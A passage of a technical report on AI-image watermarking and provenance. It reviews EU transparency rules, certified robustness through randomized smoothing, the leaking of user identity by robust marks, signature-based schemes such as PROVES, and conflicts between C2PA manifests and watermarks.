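According to ChannelNews' *AI Act*, a French trade-press explainer, the duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Ball's personal newsletter, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (2026), says that systems already on the EU market before that date have until 2 December 2026. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which companies may sign voluntarily, gives the details. ChannelNews reports that on 8 July 2026 the Commission judged the code an adequate way to show compliance,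 and that the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed this. Signing doesn't guarantee compliance, because national authorities still make that judgement (Garina, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, 2026).

The code does name transformations. Marks and detectors have to withstand:

- changes that leave pixels in place, such as noise, filtering, recompression and screenshots
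- changes that move them, such as mirroring, cropping, scaling and rotation
- the "analogue hole", such as printing and scanning a picture or filming a screen
- local changes, such as a blurred face.

Signatories also have to assess attacks that copy, remove, regenerate or modify the mark, and they choose which attacks are plausible for their product. The code doesn't mention gradients or specify whether the attacker has the detector's weights. It lets a company meet its duty to offer a detector by publishing a specification or releasing software, and either could give attackers the white-box access under which learned watermarks did worst.

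The code specifies no strengths for these edits and no numerical limit on errors. Signatories must show "low error rates" on a variety of content and use the same measures after edits and attacks. The glossary defines an error as wrongly classifying content as AI-generated. Read literally, this covers only false alarms, although the main text also requires companies to measure how accurately they detect their own marks. The code doesn't specify whether a company should report the average over edits or the worst one, or whether it should measure the FPR on edited pictures. Test content should be new to the system where possible, but the code has no such rule for edits, so a company may test on the same family of edits it trained on.

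Until the EU's AI Office endorses a common benchmark, companies test against internal benchmarks and industry practice, and may bring in independent experts. Under the code, a company's marks are judged together. This suits the usual pairing of signed metadata with a watermark, but a screenshot removes the metadata, and the result then depends on the watermark alone. Two companies could both truthfully report that their watermark survives cropping, one after trimming 2% from the edges at an FPR of 5%, and the other after cutting away half the picture at an FPR of 0.1%. Both reports would be acceptable under Article 50 and the code unless an authority asked for the transformation strengths and the threshold.

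## What can be proved about a detector, and what do the proofs leave out?

The detection rates in the earlier sections come from attacks that somebody tried, and a better attack could lower them. A certificate removes that doubt, but only for changes below a stated size. A digital signature proves that the holder of a secret key approved a piece of data. Both kinds of proof are sound, but they don't cover many of the attacks in this report.

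### Randomized smoothing

Neural networks are usually too complicated for a tight proof about their behaviour. Randomized smoothing gets around this by running the network on thousands of copies of the image, each with its own random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value. The detector then returns the most common answer, or the median if the answers are numbers.

Suppose the network gives the right answer on a share p of the noisy copies. An attacker who changes the picture by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, but most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, so the share can't drop suddenly. The worst case is a network whose right and wrong answers lie on either side of a flat boundary, directly across the attacker's path. The share of right answers then falls to

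Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The vote changes only when this share reaches one half, so the answer is safe for every change with an ℓ2 norm below

r = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.1 and p = 99%, for example, r is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.233. A change of 0.1 could lower the share of correct answers to 91% at worst, which is still a majority.

A tester can only estimate p from a sample, so the certificate uses a cautious lower estimate. If 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies give the right answer, p is at least 98.65% with 99.9% confidence, and the radius shrinks to 0.22. Even if all 10,000 do, the radius can't exceed 0.32. Testing more copies raises this limit very slowly, so a larger radius needs more noise.

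### Three ways to smooth a watermark

Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark*, applied this method to HiDDeN, a learned watermark, with a 30-bit message. They tried three versions:

- Multi-class smoothing takes a majority vote on each bit separately. The certified accuracy for a change of size R is the share of bits that are correct and have a radius of at least R.
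- Multi-label smoothing asks which bits are most likely to be 1 in each noisy copy, and keeps the positions that come up most often.
- Regression smoothing counts the matching bits in each noisy copy and takes the median of the counts.

Regression smoothing had the lowest certified error rates, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to its accounting for correlations between bits. Suppose that noise always flips exactly three of the 30 bits, but different ones each time. Each bit is right in 90% of the copies and has a radius of 0.128. Beyond that radius, multi-class smoothing guarantees nothing, as if one small change could flip all 30 bits at once. Regression smoothing uses the number of matching bits, which is 27 in every copy, and so certifies the picture up to the ceiling of 0.32.

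The detector flags a picture when at least 25 bits match. Jiang and colleagues report a false positive rate below one in 10,000, but it is about 1.6 in 10,000 if the bits behave like coin flips. The median number of matching bits reaches 25 when at least half the copies do, so regression smoothing amounts to a vote among the copies on whether to flag the picture. The table shows what a certificate requires at σ = 0.1, before allowing for sampling error.

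| Certified radius (ℓ2) | Noisy copies that must give the right answer | The same change spread evenly, in steps of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84.1% | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 97.7% | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | 99.87% | 0.35 |

The detector is correct when a marked picture has at least 25 matching bits or an unmarked one has fewer than 25, so the same proof covers evasion and forgery. The certified false negative rate is the share of marked pictures that miss the requirement at a given radius, and the certified false positive rate is the same share for unmarked pictures. Both rates rise with the radius and, with these settings, must be 100% beyond 0.32.

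Jiang and colleagues also found that training HiDDeN on noisy pictures made the certified false negative rate much lower and the certified false positive rate slightly lower. A lower threshold reduced missed marks but raised false alarms. Too little noise gave small radii, while too much stopped the decoder from reading the mark. Their formulas require sorting the noisy copies from lowest accuracy to highest, because the order printed in the paper would swap the upper and lower bounds.

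Smoothing also helped against attacks outside the certificate. Under JPEG compression down to quality 20, the smoothed detector missed almost no marked pictures, while the original missed up to a quarter. A query-based forgery attack worked on the original detector at the usual threshold but failed on the smoothed one. Jiang and colleagues also ran a white-box attack that accounted for the smoothing, but at each step it followed the gradient of only one noisy copy, the one with the median accuracy. Averaging gradients over many copies, as in expectation over transformation, might work better, so the measured resistance beyond the certified radius is an upper bound on the true resistance.

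### How big is the certified radius?

Jiang and colleagues used 128 by 128 pixel images, which have 49,152 values. At that size, an ℓ2 radius of 0.32 lets an attacker change every value by about 0.37 of an 8-bit step, or one value in seven by a full step. The usual test budget of 8/255 allows a change with an ℓ2 norm of about 7.0, more than 20 times the 0.32 ceiling. A copy with a PSNR of 40 dB, which most people would find identical to the original, is at an ℓ2 distance of 2.2 from it.

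Geometric edits are even further outside the range the certificates cover. If neighbouring pixel values typically differ by five steps, shifting the picture by one pixel changes it by about 4.3. Redrawing it at 22 to 25 dB, as in the tests by Liu and colleagues, changes it by 12 to 18. Nemecek and colleagues cite a proof that generative AI can remove a broad class of invisible watermarks. This proof doesn't contradict the certificates, because it concerns much larger pixel changes.

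More noise gives a larger radius, but the embedder then needs to add a stronger mark. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!*, measured this tradeoff for StegaStamp with 100-bit messages. They smoothed the yes-or-no decision directly and used 100,000 noisy copies, which raises the maximum radius to 3.81σ. The table gives the PSNR of marked everyday photographs, again at 128 by 128 pixels, and the largest radius the formula allows.

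| Noise in training and smoothing (σ) | PSNR of marked pictures | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8 dB | – |
| 0.1 | 27.2 dB | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 24.0 dB | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 19.9 dB | 1.91 |

At σ = 0.5 the mark changes a typical pixel value by about 26 steps, which is easy to see, and the radius is still less than a third of what an 8/255 attack can use. Covering that attack fully would require a σ of about 1.8, nearly twice the range from black to white.

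Smoothing hardly reduced detection on clean pictures. Averaged over two watermarks, two datasets and three noise levels, the share of bits read correctly fell from 93.0% to 90.6%, and almost every marked picture still passed verification. But checking one picture took about 4.5 seconds on one dataset and 12.7 on another, compared with under a second without smoothing. At 4.5 seconds each, checking a million uploads a day would keep about 52 such machines busy around the clock.

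Zhang and colleagues report an average certified accuracy of 99.57% under Gaussian noise. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the detector both verifies correctly and certifies. Their plots show it falling to zero at a certain radius, as the ceiling predicts. HiDDeN reached 100% even in settings where the decoder read only about 75% of the bits correctly, so its threshold must be fairly loose. A certified accuracy of 100% is hard to interpret without the false positive rate at that threshold.

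They also certified geometric changes by applying noise to the six numbers that describe an affine transformation (a mix of rotation, scaling, shearing and shifting). At their highest noise level, the radius is at most 0.114. If the six numbers are offsets from an unchanged picture, this covers a rotation of up to about 4.6 degrees, or a central crop that trims 8% of the width and height and enlarges the rest. It does not cover the crop to the central half that defeated Tree-Ring. Each certificate also covers only one kind of change, so neither covers a picture that is tilted by three degrees and then recompressed. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, the smoothed detectors recognised all 100 pictures with combined changes, but no proof covers such combinations.

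### Robust marks can leak the user's identity

Zhang and colleagues found that training a watermark to resist removal can make it easier to forge. They assume a service that embeds a fixed secret message in each user's pictures and later checks whether a picture carries it. Subtracting the original picture from the marked one leaves a residual. Residuals from one user resemble one another when they should look like noise, and the decoder can often extract the user's message from them. An attacker can use this to group a user's pictures, make other pictures appear to come from that user, or work out the secret message.

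Robust training makes the leak worse because the encoder learns to put more of the message into the pixels so that it survives noise, and the decoder gets better at decoding damaged signals, including a residual without its image. The table shows the percentage of message bits that the attacker got right, averaged over StegaStamp and HiDDeN on two datasets. Guessing would give 50%.

| | Ordinary training | Training on distortions | Smoothing, Gaussian noise | Smoothing, affine noise |
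|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged pictures | 65.5 | 78.4 | 76.8 | 74.6 |
| Forged pictures, with the remedy | 59.9 | 75.9 | 69.5 | 67.7 |
| Extracted messages | 72.3 | 82.5 | 81.8 | 78.5 |
| Extracted messages, with the remedy | 68.8 | 72.5 | 75.5 | 73.5 |

Smoothing is therefore part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues keep it but add a term to the encoder's training, called residual information loss, which rewards the encoder when the decoder can read the message from the marked picture but not from the residual. They derive the term from information theory, but one step assumes that the residual already reveals nothing about the message, which is what the term is supposed to achieve. The measurements are better evidence, and they show a partial improvement. Even with the term, a smoothed watermark leaked more on average than an ordinary watermark trained without it. Certified accuracy hardly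 changed, but the average PSNR of the marked pictures fell from 24.1 to 22.7 dB under Gaussian smoothing.

The two watermarks also differ greatly, which the averages don't show. For StegaStamp on photographs of faces, Gaussian smoothing raised the accuracy of forged messages from 84.8% to 98.6%, and the remedy lowered it to 93.0%. A 100-bit detector with an FPR of one in a million accepts an image when about 74 or more bits match, so a typical forgery would still pass easily. HiDDeN's forgeries matched about 46% to 65% of the bits, but HiDDeN also read its own genuine marks less reliably.

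Most of these tests gave the attacker the original pictures, which a real attacker seldom has. When Zhang and colleagues estimated the originals with an autoencoder instead, the bit accuracy of forged StegaStamp watermarks on everyday photographs fell from 91–97% to 66–72% under Gaussian smoothing. On average, that is enough to pass a threshold of 63 bits, set for a 1% FPR, but not one of 74 bits. The leak is therefore a serious risk for a service with a loose threshold, and a smaller risk for one with a strict threshold whose users keep their originals private.

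### Signing a picture that will change

Signatures avoid this problem because checking them doesn't require a secret. The signer has a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to verify a signature. Producing a valid signature for new data without the secret key would take about 2¹²⁸ steps at the usual security level. An attacker can't use gradients to find a nearby input that passes the check, as they could with a decoder, because changing a single bit of the data invalidates the signature.

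But pictures change in ordinary use. Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, ask whether a watermark can survive these changes, resist forgery and be checkable by anyone. They start with a simple scheme that meets the last two conditions. The signer ignores the lowest bit of every pixel value, signs what remains and writes the signature into the lowest bits. For example, 154 and 155 are both signed as 77, and the choice between them stores one bit of the signature. No value changes by more than 1, so the PSNR is at least 48 dB. The scheme needs no metadata, but recompression invalidates the signature, as it does PP-Mark's proof.

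In a version that survives recompression, the signer signs an embedding of the picture instead of its pixels, then hides the embedding and its signature in the picture with an ordinary robust watermark. The checker extracts both and verifies that the signature is valid for the hidden embedding and that the picture being checked has a similar embedding. Fairoze and colleagues prove that, if these parts work, the scheme survives the edits that both the watermark and the embedding tolerate. Its error rate is at most the sum of the watermark's and the embedding's error rates, plus a negligible amount for the signature.

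The embedding is the weak part, because a forger can copy the hidden data from a genuine picture into a different one, then alter that picture until its embedding matches the genuine picture's. The signature stays valid because the signed data is unchanged. Fairoze and colleagues tested how hard such matches are to produce, using pairs of pictures from Copydays, a copy-detection dataset. They ran 20 steps of PGD to push the embeddings of true copies apart and those of unrelated pictures together. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the AUC of SSCD, a copy-detection model, fell from 0.986 to 0.057, which means SSCD nearly always scored unrelated pictures as more similar than true copies.

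The AUC of 0.057 can't be converted into a forgery rate, because it combines two attacks and a forger needs only the one that gives unrelated pictures similar embeddings. The attack was also basic, though, and Fairoze and colleagues expect attacks designed for each model to do better. They noticed that more accurate embedding models tended to resist slightly more, with DINOv2 ahead of the rest, and hope that future models will be robust enough. Adversarial training is a more direct way to make models robust, but even the adversarially trained OSCAR-Net matched about a third of edited copies that had been attacked to their originals, and a signature scheme needs that rate to be negligible.

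The hidden data also takes up a lot of space. An ECDSA signature has 512 bits and a BLS signature at least 384, while TrustMark can carry at most about 200. An embedding of 768 numbers, the size DinoHash starts from, takes another 6,144 bits even at 8 bits per number. Fairoze and colleagues still doubt that capacity will prevent deployment, because the mark could hold just a reference to a database with the full data. That would work, but nobody could check a picture while the database was offline.

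The scheme by Fairoze and colleagues does not stop an attacker from destroying the watermark, and they note that no known watermark resists removal by someone with white-box access.

### PROVES: signing what a picture shows

Another approach is to sign statements about the content. Xie, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2021), in *PROVES*, built a system in which a trusted camera signs the raw pixels and sends the picture to a central server, called the notary. The notary finds the faces, computes a list of numbers for each one, records their positions and decides whether the picture was taken indoors or outdoors. It signs these results, and the camera stores them in the file.

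When a reader's browser later loads an edited copy, the notary repeats the analysis. It pairs faces in the original and the copy whose numbers have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, then finds the scaling and shift that best explain their new positions. It applies these to every original face to find where each should be in the copy. If a face should be outside the picture, the notary treats it as cropped and issues a notice, but if a face that should be inside is missing or different, it raises an alarm.

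Xie and colleagues applied random scaling, shifts, rotations of up to five degrees and colour changes to 754 group photographs with 3,705 faces. With the better of two face networks, verification failed on 0.1% of the faces. The threshold separated genuine faces from impostors well against an attacker who had trained a substitute network on similar data, at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. The system was vulnerable to an attacker who had the real network. Adversarial training reduced this vulnerability but raised the failure rate on honest edits from 0.1% to 7%, or from about four faces to about 260 in a test of this size. It also made the system somewhat weaker against the substitute attack.

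The indoor-outdoor check was easier to fool. Before adversarial training, even the attack built on a substitute network was highly effective. After training, the classifier could correctly classify over 90% of unattacked images while attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time. That may be useful as a warning, but it is much less certain than the word "signature" suggests.

The cryptography in PROVES proves what the notary's networks output for the original picture. The check that a new picture still matches relies on the same networks, which attackers can fool. The system also covers only the categories it signs. Someone could change the text on a protester's sign without moving a face or changing the scene from outdoors to indoors, and PROVES would verify the result. The signed data is stored in the file's metadata, which many sites strip on upload.

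### When the signature and the watermark disagree

Signed metadata and watermarks are often recommended together, on the theory that one will survive if the other fails. Nemecek and colleagues studied cases where both survive but contradict each other. They took the 500 Stable Diffusion XL images they had marked with Pixel Seal and signed each one twice. One manifest recorded that a generative model had created the picture. The other recorded only an edit in a program called "PhotoEditor/2.0" and omitted the source-type field, as the C2PA standard allows. Both manifests were valid and signed with the same certificate.

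An "Integrity Clash" occurs when an image has a valid manifest that doesn't disclose AI use and a watermark that indicates AI. Producing one doesn't require breaking cryptography or using gradients. It could even happen without bad intent, for instance if someone opens a watermarked AI picture in a C2PA-compliant editor, adjusts it slightly and exports it. The standard doesn't require the editor to check for a watermark before signing.

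Nemecek and colleagues submitted the same picture to Content Credentials Verify, a public checking site, once with each manifest. The site described it as AI-generated with the first manifest and as edited by a person with the second. Its only warning was that it didn't recognise the issuer of the researchers' own certificate, so a picture signed by an approved program would have raised no warning.

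They then wrote a joint check that reads the manifest and the watermark and reports a conflict when a valid manifest does not mention AI but the watermark is present. It classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including 1,500 that had undergone JPEG compression, a 10% crop or a simulated screenshot before signing. The perfect score mainly shows that Pixel Seal survived those edits, with at least 90% of its bits intact in every image. The rest of the check only reads a field that the researchers had filled in themselves.

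The joint check depends entirely on the watermark, but the test included no attack on it. If an attacker removes the watermark, the check gives the same result as for an honest photograph, with a valid manifest and no sign of AI. Nemecek and colleagues acknowledge that this case is arguably more dangerous than a clash between the manifest and the watermark. An attacker could also add a forged AI watermark to a photographer's genuine, signed picture, which would make the photographer appear to have hidden its origin. Ko and Kim's white-box tests suggest that such a forgery would be easy.

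The false alarm rate is also uncertain. Only 500 of the test images had no watermark, and all of those came from an image generator. The detector raised no false alarms on them, which shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.6%. A rate of 0.6% would mean about 6,000 wrongly flagged pictures in a million signed uploads.
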